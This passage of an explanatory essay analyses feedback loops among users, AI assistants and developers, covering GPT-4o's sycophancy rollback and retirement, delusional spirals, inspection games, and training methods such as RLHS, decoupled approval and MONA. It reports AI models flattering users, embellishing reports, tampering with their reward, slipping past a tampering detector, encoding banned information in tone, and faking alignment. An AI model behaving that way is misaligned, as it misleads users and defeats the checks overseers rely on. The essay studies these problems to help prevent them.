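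Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If a second change adds another signal with the same scores and weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. Testing either change alone would have shown the honest answer still winning.

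OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a small number of ordinary users had seemed to like it in a trial.

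User approval helped both to train the model and to judge the result, so a flaw in that signal would affect both. In deciding to launch, OpenAI gave more weight to what trial users liked at the time than to its testers' doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it still had the old model and didn't need to train a new one.

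The rollback was in line with OpenAI's own reference for the model's behaviour, since its published guidelines discourage sycophancy. OpenAI was also watching user feedback and protecting its reputation, and it doesn't separate these influences in its account. Users who liked the flattering version lost it too.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people discover a mistake later, as the woman with the backup did, but not when their wants have changed to fit what the assistant gave them.

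The later account contains a more independent safeguard. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Strong user approval could outweigh another weighted signal, but it can't outweigh a veto. The veto still depends on somebody at the company being willing to use it.

### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says it did so after some subscribers made clear that they wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

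The removal followed OpenAI's reference for which models to offer, and the return followed the protesters'. This looks like countercontrol, because the company wanted to keep its customers and its good name, the protest threatened both, and the company did what the protesters asked. It is less clear how many of the protesters had worked out what would move OpenAI. Many may have been upset and said so, which is closer to Skinner's version of countercontrol than to what the boy with the tokens did.

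The protesters' success lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. According to The Decoder, the company's explanation was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. This figure understates demand because people without a subscription couldn't choose GPT-4o. If the total was close to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in spring 2025, 0.1% would be about half a million people.

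OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that businesses and educational institutions could keep using GPT-4o longer than other customers, until 3 April, in custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT). Individual subscribers had delayed the company's decision but could not reverse it permanently, so the outcome for them once again followed OpenAI's reference.

### Whose goals the protest served

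Users who protested against GPT-4o's removal may have been defending their own goals against a company that had taken away something they relied on. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have shaped what they wanted and was now acting on its maker through them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The paper leans towards interpreting the protest as grief over losing a model rather than a reasoned judgement about lost abilities.

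*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the loss of GPT-4o and found signs of attachment to the model, such as companionship, in 27%. Other people had practical complaints because they had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and some said that losing it without notice had hurt their business. About 6% of posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

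Comments in Japanese and English collected by *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also varied. One person had cried all morning over the lost bond, while another complained only that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection and found that about 30% of the posts it could classify dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in the company. Another 11% were about organising the protest, and nearly 10% were about users' rights and AI governance.

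Powers's definition of control counts against the strongest version of the second reading, because a model that controlled whether it stayed in service would have to act when somebody threatened to remove it. In these accounts the users acted, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised them.

Users' attachment to a model could keep it in service even if the model has no aim of staying there. Training on approval favours warmth, some people become attached to a warm model, and those people protest when the company removes it. If companies regularly gave in, the models that inspire the most attachment would stay in service longest. The protests would select for those models much as birds selected for colour in peppered moths.

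A better replacement would help separate the two readings. Someone who wanted GPT-4o for her writing should stop objecting once another model does the job just as well, while someone attached to GPT-4o itself would still want it back. That attachment wouldn't prove that her wants had been captured, since people also become attached to friends without the friendship serving only the friend. As with the companion app, it would help to know what she wanted beforehand and how her other goals had fared. The posts can't show this, because they come only from people who chose to write them, and they record what those people wanted after using GPT-4o, often for months.

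The first reading therefore has better support, at least for people who had built their work around the model. The second is plausible for some people who were attached to the model, but nobody has shown how many. Either way, the complaint about losing a choice is reasonable, since people can want notice and a say in such decisions without a model teaching them to.

### The developer's own goals

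The developer is a third controller because it has its own references. It wants to keep its customers and its reputation, avoid causing harm, and limit spending on running old models. These goals can conflict with each other and with the user's. For example, more warmth may keep a lonely customer subscribing, while the company's safety staff want less of it.

Many of the Reddit users thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people engaged. The rollback doesn't fit such a simple plan, since the company withdrew a version that its trial users had liked. But the launch shows that users' approval of a model could outweigh the doubts of people whose job was to judge its behaviour.

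Developers can help users most by correcting errors that users can't see. Someone who enjoys false praise won't complain about it, but a developer can test for it and remove it. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding such tests to its launch process.

The effect of a developer's corrections depends on what the developer measures. If a company measured only how often people came back, and flattery brought them back more often, it would treat any loss of flattery as an error and correct it. Concern for reputation protects users better, though mainly against faults that become public. People could believe a false message about a backup for a long time before the fault became public.

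A correction that helps most people can take away something that others valued. Users described the models that came after GPT-4o as "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. OpenAI may have overcorrected, or these users may have been used to more warmth. Either way, one default can't suit everyone, as the company admitted. If half the users want a warmth of 8 out of 10 and half want 2, a default of 5 leaves everyone 3 points from what they want.

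After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let people choose between several default personalities. This can remove the conflict over warmth, because each user sets her own assistant's tone instead of competing over a shared one. But the choice doesn't protect someone who picks constant praise and then relies on the assistant to judge a business plan. To address this, a developer could let the user set the tone but keep its own standard for accuracy, so that even an assistant with the warmest personality would tell her if the plan was weak.

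Some users would object to that too, and the developer would have to decide whether to give way. Marken warns in *Social Control* that a controller who always changes its reference to avoid conflict may become a "doormat", because others notice and come to rely on it giving way. A developer that gave in to every protest would have no standard of its own left for correcting a model that people liked too much.

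## Which arrangements last

The users who protested over GPT-4o got it back for about six months, so an arrangement can look settled and still be temporary. An arrangement is stable if the person's control loop and the assistant's both return to it after a small push. If someone opens a window in a heated room for five minutes, the temperature dips and then recovers. A pencil balanced on its point falls over after the slightest push, because any tilt keeps growing.

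A stable arrangement needn't be a good one. There are six main candidates, and the last ends the relationship altogether.

| Arrangement | Error that remains | Who could notice | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | A little, which the person can see | The person | Faking becomes cheaper than working, or she stops checking |
| Compromise under strain | Some on each side | Both sides | One side runs out of effort, withdraws or changes its goal |
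| Domination | Nearly all of it on the losing side | The losing side | The loser gains more room to act, leaves or gives up the goal |
| Capture | Little that the person feels, though her original goal is unmet | A friend, an auditor, the developer, or she herself later on | Consequences she can't overlook, or strong outside evidence |
| Cycling | An error that rises and falls | Anyone who keeps records for a whole cycle | Faster information or gentler corrections |
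| The person leaves | Whatever she came for, unless she gets it elsewhere | The person, and the company if enough people go | A better offer, or the lack of an alternative |

Compromise and domination each leave at least one party dissatisfied, and that party always has a reason to change the arrangement. But domination can turn into capture if the loser stops wanting what she can't get.

Service has a different weakness. When an assistant has been right for months, its user has little reason to keep checking its work, but her checks are part of what made honest work worthwhile for the assistant.

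Capture through changed wants is stable only in that the person becomes content again after every push, even though his wants stay changed. If friends take the man in the new city out more often for a month, the number of evenings out he wants and the number he has soon match again, but at a slightly higher level than before.

### Why capture can last

The woman with the false backup perceives no error, so she has no reason to act until she needs her photographs. Suppose her laptop has a 1% chance of failing each month. The chance that she is still content is 0.99¹², or 89%, after a year and 55% after five years. If she tried to restore one photograph a month, she would discover the problem within weeks.

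Small challenges from other people may not help a user. If a friend doubts that the user's backup works, the user can ask the assistant, which shows her a list of copied files, and the doubt disappears. Some people do see through such reassurance. About 1.3% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues collected was about losing trust in an assistant because its feedback is meaningless if it validates any position.

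### Delusional spirals

The best-studied form of capture is the delusional spiral, in which someone becomes dangerously sure of an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but the spiral continued.

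Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but assumes the chatbot chooses its facts at random. She starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. In a fraction π of rounds, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. In the other rounds, it accurately reports one of the two facts, chosen at random.

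Each misleading report multiplies a user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. Twelve more misleading reports than truthful ones take her from 50% to over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. If the chatbot never flatters, the chance of this is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When it always flattered, half of the simulated users spiraled, depending largely on which view they voiced first. Even when it flattered in only a tenth of rounds, the rate was significantly higher than with no flattery. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

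Chandra and colleagues count anyone who ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, so their rate doesn't separate lasting false beliefs from passing ones. A rough calculation from the same settings shows when a false belief would last. If a user is already certain of the falsehood, 40% of the chatbot's reports mislead her when it picks them at random. When it flatters her but has to stick to real facts, it can mislead her unless both available facts support the truth, so 64% of its reports mislead. Her belief lasts only if more than half of all reports mislead her, which requires the share of flattering replies, π, to be above about 42%, or about 17% if the chatbot may invent facts. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models answered sycophantically 50 to 70% of the time.

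When a truthful chatbot always flatters, a user whose confidence in a false claim is below about 71% tends to drift back towards the truth. Above that tipping point, she tends to drift further away, although she never hears anything false.

Warning users about flattery reduces the risk of a spiral but does not eliminate it. Far fewer conversations ended in a spiral when the simulated user knew that the chatbot might flatter and tried to estimate how often it did. The risk was then highest at moderate levels of flattery, because the user could detect heavy flattery. Chatbots that selected which truths to tell deceived these wary users more often than chatbots that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

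Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, get a similar tipping point from a single equation. Let H be the logarithm of the person's odds on the false view, so that H is zero when she is undecided. For someone with no initial leaning,

rate of change of H = aH − 2r · sinh(H) − E

Here r measures how strongly she returns to doubt on her own, and E is the strength of outside evidence for the truth. The gain a is the assistant's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. With no outside evidence, doubt is stable if a is below 2r. Above that, doubt is unstable, and she ends up sure of one view or the other.

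If r is 0.5 and a is 2, she settles at about 90% confidence in the falsehood. Evidence of strength 0.8 lowers her confidence only to 84%, and it recovers when the evidence stops. Evidence of strength 0.95 lowers it to about 8%, and she still favors the truth afterwards. A captured person can therefore resist many modest objections and still change her mind after one that is strong enough. The units are arbitrary, though, and Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit the equation to data.

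The strongest evidence from real conversations comes from Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another. A statistical model with no influence from chatbot to person fitted the logs much worse than one with influence in both directions.

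The person's messages affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, and this contributed nearly three times as much on average as any other influence. Neither simulation includes this tendency. If the estimate is right, starting a new conversation may work better than arguing in the old one, at least when the chatbot has no memory of the old one.

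Most of the logs came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. Mehta and colleagues also couldn't run an experiment, since provoking delusions would be unethical, and the order of messages is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. But other findings also suggest that the chatbot helps sustain the belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user and that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses transcripts from 18 users, finds that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals.

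Other people can supply the strong push. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a social network in which people also move towards their neighbours' views. A few well-connected "teachers" learn the truth at a steady pace, ignore everyone else's opinion and eventually move the group out of its false belief. In this model, for a fixed budget, a few fast-learning teachers work better than many slow ones if they start out deeply mistaken, but having more teachers works better if they know better from the start.

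This depends on people continuing to listen to one another. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with real social life among users of a flattering assistant, which could weaken the ties that would help them recover.

### Checking as a game

The person can also check the assistant's reports herself. But checking takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant embellishes. Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game. Suppose an assistant reports on a task, and the payoffs are as follows.

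| | She checks | She doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant embellishes | Assistant −4, person −1 | Assistant +1, person −20 |
| The assistant is honest | Assistant 0, person −1 | Assistant 0, person 0 |

The assistant gains g = 1 if it embellishes a report and the human doesn't check it, and loses L = 4 if she catches the embellishment. Checking lowers her payoff by k = 1 but prevents a loss of D = 20 if the report is false.

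No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the assistant never embellished, she would stop checking. The assistant would then gain by embellishing, and she would start checking again. The two are in equilibrium only if each is indifferent between its options. If she checks a fraction y of reports, embellishing gains the assistant (1 − y)g − yL on average, which is zero when y = g/(g + L), or 20%. If the assistant embellishes a fraction x, checking gains her xD − k on average, which is zero when x = k/D, or 5%.

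The assistant's rate of embellishment depends on the person's losses, while her rate of checking depends on the assistant's penalty. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, she checks only 10% of the time and the assistant still embellishes 5% of its reports, so the share of all reports that are false and unchecked rises from 4% to 4.5%. If k, her loss from making a check, is halved instead, embellishment falls to 2.5%. Her average loss in equilibrium is always k, so she benefits from a lower k but not from a heavier penalty.

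The two sides may never reach this point by learning. Suppose each gradually does more of whatever has worked best for it. When embellishment is above 5%, people check more. Once they check over 20% of reports, embellishment declines. When it falls below 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so people check less, and once they check under 20% of reports, embellishment rises again. Nothing in the basic equations damps this cycle, so a disturbance only moves the two rates onto a larger or smaller one.

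In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) studied the same game between citizens and law enforcers who copy more successful peers. In finite populations, chance eventually breaks the cycle and everyone in a group ends up doing the same thing. Heavy penalties then do suppress crime, as do penalties barely larger than the gain from it, while those in between carry the greatest risk. If inspectors are very rare, the outcome depends instead on the starting point. When crime begins below k/D, inspection dies out first and crime takes over. A good early record could therefore be dangerous if it leads the few people who check to stop checking.

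The person does better if she can commit to a rate of checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over time. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. In the present example, if she checked a random 21% of reports, the assistant would lose 0.05 on average by embellishing. An assistant that responded to this incentive would be honest, and her average loss from checking would be 0.21 per report instead of 1. With heavier penalties, a lower rate of checking would be enough.

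A trained model won't necessarily adjust to how often the user checks its reports, however. With fixed weights, it has no score to lose during the conversation, and it may have no information about how often she checks. If it embellishes a fixed 3% of reports, she does best never to check. At 8%, she should check every report, because she loses 1 per report by checking and an average of 1.6 by not checking. Checking then reduces her losses but doesn't change how often the model embellishes.

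If training uses users' ratings, it responds to the combined effect of everyone's checks. If a tenth of users check everything and the rest check nothing, embellishing still earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average. Training would then favour embellishing, and careful users would get the same assistant as careless ones. The model may also have learned to recognise when it is being checked, a possibility the game leaves out.

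### Corrections that arrive late

Delay can also produce cycles, even when nobody is trying to get away with anything. Let x be how far an assistant's warmth exceeds what its developer wants. The developer corrects it at a rate k (which no longer means the cost of a check) but works from reports that are τ months old:

rate of change of x = −k · (the value of x τ months ago)

At the boundary between recovery and growing swings, x keeps swinging by the same amount, as cos(ωt) does. Its rate of change is −ω · sin(ωt), and its value a quarter of a cycle earlier was sin(ωt). The equation therefore holds if k equals ω and the delay τ is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2. Substituting k for ω puts the boundary at kτ = π/2, or about 1.57, and the loop is stable only if kτ is below that value.

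Suppose the assistant starts 2 points too warm and reports take three months.

| Correction rate (k, per month) | kτ | Lowest point of the first swing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | No overshoot | Warmth settles smoothly |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 points too cold | The swings die out |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 points too cold | The swings grow |

In the last row, the developer cuts warmth by 1.2 points a month for three months in response to complaints about the original model. When the first reports of a change arrive, the assistant is already 1.6 points too cold, and it gets colder while the reports still describe earlier versions.

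A developer that hears about problems sooner can correct them more forcefully. With a delay of two weeks, the limit on the strength of its corrections is about 3.1 per month instead of 0.52. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery reached OpenAI within days, but people may take months to notice that an assistant has changed what they want, so corrections based on that later evidence should be gentler.

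### Fast loops and slow surroundings

The speed of each loop also affects which side adapts to the other. A fast loop can settle before a slow one changes much, so the fast loop adapts to the slow one as if it were fixed. During a conversation, for example, the user adapts to the model's habits because they change more slowly than her own.

When an assistant is retrained on user ratings, those ratings come from people who have already adapted to it. Suppose an assistant's answers are too long, and within a week its users learn to add "be brief" to every request. Their ratings recover, so the next training run does little to shorten the answers. Everyone keeps typing the two extra words, and each new user has to learn to add them. This arrangement is stable because the users are good at controlling the length of the answers they see.

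The fast side still has some influence because it determines what the slow side observes. If the same users gave low ratings before adding the instruction, training would have an error to correct. When the two loops run at similar speeds, neither side can treat the other as fixed, and each may respond to behavior that has already changed.

### Penalties over many generations of models

The developer's decisions about which models to keep, copy and replace form an even slower loop. Lo and Zhao (2026) treat this as natural selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an AI lineage is a family of systems with a shared design. Each system either spends some of its resources on helping people, which they call alignment, or uses all of them to copy itself. Lineages that leave more copies become more common, without any system having to plan it.

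Helping people has a cost, so it survives only if people favour the systems that help. One way they can do this is by repairing those systems after a failure that hits a whole lineage at once. If people offer repairs but no other reward, selection favours a share of helpful behaviour equal to

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each training cycle, c is the cost of helping, and s is how accurately people direct repairs to helpful systems. The last quantity, h, is the lineage's ability to repair itself, relative to people's ability to repair it.

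The share is 40% when p is 2%, c is 5%, accuracy is perfect and the lineage does not repair itself. It drops to 28% if accuracy falls to 90%, and to zero if the lineage can also repair itself about 23% as well as people can. Steady rewards can work better than repairs, and selection favours full alignment if well-aimed rewards make up for what the lineage loses by helping.

People can also penalise systems they judge to be self-directed by limiting how much those systems are copied. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under this penalty, with no shared failures or rewards. A display type loses 15% of its growth by looking aligned, an escape type loses 20% by spreading outside human control, and a genuinely compliant type loses 10%. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time.

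| Type | Growth with a penalty of 0.1 | Growth with a penalty of 0.3 | Growth with a penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% (wins) | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89% | 87% (wins) | 82% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% (wins) |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The percentages are relative to the growth of an unpenalised self-directed system. Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, the penalty is too weak to outweigh the disadvantage of helping. Above it, the penalty hurts compliant systems misjudged by evaluators so much that systems do better by looking aligned than by being aligned.

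More accurate evaluation solves this. If the error rate were 5% instead of 10%, the upper limit would disappear and compliance would win even under the maximum penalty. Better checks also work better than harsher penalties in the inspection game, but there harsh penalties fail because they lead people to check less. Here they fail even though people check as much as before.

The result depends on the assumption that display always fools the evaluators at a fixed cost. If better evaluation raised that cost, there would be more room for strong penalties. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

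Compliance may not last if people stop penalizing systems by restricting copies and then treat all systems alike, because helpful systems are still at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is 5% per training cycle and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its former value in one generation. People may also stop trying to tell the two apart, because whoever does so makes the effort alone while everyone shares the benefit. In the model, selection eliminates such people if they get no private advantage from their effort. Users who rate answers carefully face much the same problem.

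### When people leave

A user who leaves an assistant ends their own arrangement with it, but also changes the mix of users whose ratings train it. Suppose half of an assistant's users like flattery and half dislike it. If half of those who dislike it leave, two-thirds of the remaining users like it. Training on their ratings then makes the assistant more flattering, which gives the remaining dissatisfied users another reason to leave.

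*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines this process in politics. It draws on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Of the participants, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test how such sorting could affect models, the researchers trained pairs of identical open models, one on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican one. On new questions that divide the parties, the two models in a pair gave different answers 12% of the time for Mistral, 21% for GPT-OSS and 41% for Qwen. Random variation in training could explain some of this, but in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction.

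They then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Users prefer models close to their own position on a scale from −1 to 1, and each model moves towards the average feedback of its users:

new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the model's current position, f is its users' average feedback, η is how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ is how strongly every model is pulled back towards the centre. Small initial differences between models grew, and the models usually kept their initial left-to-right order.

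The definition of stability gives a rough condition for when a shared centre is unstable. Let α measure how strongly users care about political fit. When the models are still close together, a model that moves one unit to the right attracts users whose average position is about 0.41α units further right. The gap between the models grows if 0.41α is greater than 1 + λ/η, where λ is the strength of the pull to the centre. With the main settings (η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01), this happens when α is above about 2.9. Törnberg and colleagues used 4, but they estimate from the human experiment that values from about 1 to 4 are plausible, so a shared centre could be stable or unstable. Raising λ to 0.05 increases the threshold to about 4.9, which agrees with their finding that a stronger pull to the centre dampens the split.

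Each user in this simulation may be quite satisfied, since her model suits her better over time. But people on different sides no longer get the same account of the world, and someone who consults only one model can't see the difference.

Pooling feedback breaks the loop between each model and its own audience. In a small test with one training run per condition, the two models disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. A single company could pool feedback across its own models, but rival companies would have to share data or agree on a common standard, and someone would have to decide whose preferences that standard represents.

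The process depends on people noticing the differences that training produced and choosing models accordingly, which the researchers didn't test. Price, quality and habit could also keep mixed audiences together. But in the simulation, a habit of returning to the same model widened the split, because it kept each audience with the model it was shaping.

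## Training methods that favour meeting the goal

Pooling feedback changes whose approval trains an assistant, but people still judge by what they perceive at the time. Other methods change when people judge, which of the assistant's actions they reward, what the assistant aims for, or how hard a result is to fake. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from small models, simulated users and simple virtual worlds.

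### Judging after the consequences

The woman with the false backup would have rated her assistant differently after her laptop broke. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe a way to train on such later judgements without waiting for them:

1. An assistant advises a customer, who decides what to buy.
2. Another model simulates the outcome, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed.
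3. An evaluator learns the outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. Training makes the kinds of answer that she judged better more frequent.

An evaluator who rates an assistant immediately has to predict the outcome, so the assistant can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. For example, it could exaggerate the resolution of a television she is thinking of buying. If she sees the outcome before rating the assistant, the exaggeration doesn't help its rating, because it doesn't make the television any better.

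In the main experiment, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer scored −1 for buying a product without the feature she needed and 0 for buying nothing. If the product had the feature, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. The table gives averages for Llama 2, a small open model.

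| When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the assistant's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Llama 2 predicted outcomes less well than the larger model, but training on its predictions still turned an average loss for customers into a gain.

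Language models played the customers and evaluators during training, so the researchers tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people. Immediately after deciding, people rated the version trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69. A developer with only these ratings would have had a slight reason to prefer the first version. But once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

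People who bought nothing received no further information, so hindsight feedback could miss an assistant that talks people out of good purchases. Slow or rare consequences are even harder to catch, because most people with a false backup would still have a working laptop after a year. A simulation can make the laptop fail every time, but only if its designers think of that. Hindsight also doesn't protect someone whose wants have changed to fit what she got, since she will approve of the outcome too.

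Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected later judgements from real life. Their browser extension prompts people to rate a conversation with an assistant after it ends, and again when an event such as a booking confirmation suggests they may have acted on the advice. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them. When their trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell, and they attributed this to checking other sources or revisiting their options rather than to the passage of time. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. The method also requires software that tracks what people do online, although this extension keeps the browsing history on the person's computer unless they agree to share it.

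Training for long-term welfare also requires someone to decide how long to wait before measuring it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that this kind of training raises questions of paternalism. An assistant trained on how people feel after five years, for example, might have good reason to ignore what they ask for today. The paper says developers should state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values.

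### Asking about an action the assistant didn't take

An older method deals with systems that can interfere with their own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system chooses two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. Training then uses that score to change only how often the system chooses the action it asked about.

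Suppose a system can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which she scores at 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the next score the system receives. In ordinary training, tampering receives 10 and work receives 1, so training reinforces tampering. Suppose instead that the system asks the supervisor to score one action while it carries out another, and that it tampers half the time. The false bonus then averages 5 whichever action it asked about. Work receives 6 on average and tampering receives 5, so work keeps the 1-point lead that the supervisor gave it.

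The researchers tested this in a virtual world where a system gathers apples. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the system could push. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 points from apples. The better of the two decoupled versions tampered in 6% of episodes and earned 13.7 points. A system whose feedback was secure also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. A version that learned from approval of each action it took, and no others, tampered in 18%. Much of the improvement therefore came from judging actions one at a time instead of rewarding the whole episode.

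The researchers also tried penalising tampering. They trained a detector that caught nearly all the tampering by an ordinary system, then made its output part of the reward. A system trained with this reward learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it.

Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper if tampering changes every score by the same amount. They think this assumption is too strong for many real situations, including their own virtual world, but suspect that the method can prevent tampering even where the assumption doesn't hold. If flattery put a user in a good mood, she might rate everything higher by the same amount, and decoupling would cancel the effect. But if flattery convinced her that flattering answers are useful, she would rate those answers higher in particular, and training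 could still favour them. The method also requires people to judge actions whose results they never see, whereas the supervisor in this experiment was a program that could already do the task well.

### Rewarding each step by foresight

An assistant that works through many steps can use early steps to secure approval later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method meant to remove the reward for doing this. An overseer scores each step by how useful she expects it to be, and training adjusts the step using only that score, not later rewards. The assistant can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful.

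In one task, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much they cover. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes.

Suppose the model can write easy tests, which all have the same answer, or thorough ones, and the judge gives either set 0.9. A program that always returns that one answer passes every easy test, while the best program the model can write passes, say, 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the judge's score to the fraction of tests passed, so easy tests lead to 1.9 and thorough ones to 1.5. Under MONA, the tests earn 0.9 either way, so training gives the model no reason to switch to easy ones. It also gives no reason to write thorough ones, unless the judge gives higher scores for coverage.

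Ordinary training produced models that wrote trivial tests and passed them, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA passed fewer of their own tests, but their programs did better on the separate set, even though the judge and scoring were the same. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could already program well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the task less natural.

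MONA doesn't prevent misconduct that succeeds in a single step. If an assistant sends a false message about a backup and the overseer believes it, MONA rewards the message. The method is better suited to preventing slow changes in what someone wants. Suppose an assistant could make the man in the new city content by gradually discouraging him from going out. Ordinary training over many conversations could reward the first discouraging remark for the contentment it eventually produced. MONA would reward the remark only according to how good an overseer thought it was as advice.

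Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about using hindsight to judge a model's actions. They conclude that approval shouldn't depend on outcomes, since a system may find ways to influence outcomes that no overseer understands. In another of their tasks, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide whether to lend, but the data rewarded decisions that used nationality. When approval depended on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the task, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary.

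However, the loan task was deliberately designed with a flawed outcome that rewarded discrimination, while the outcome in the shopping task was close to what the customer wanted. Hindsight is therefore more useful when the result is easy to measure and the assistant can't distort the measurement, and foresight when an overseer can judge a step but can't trust the eventual result.

MONA's main drawback is that a system won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been unlikely to produce AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

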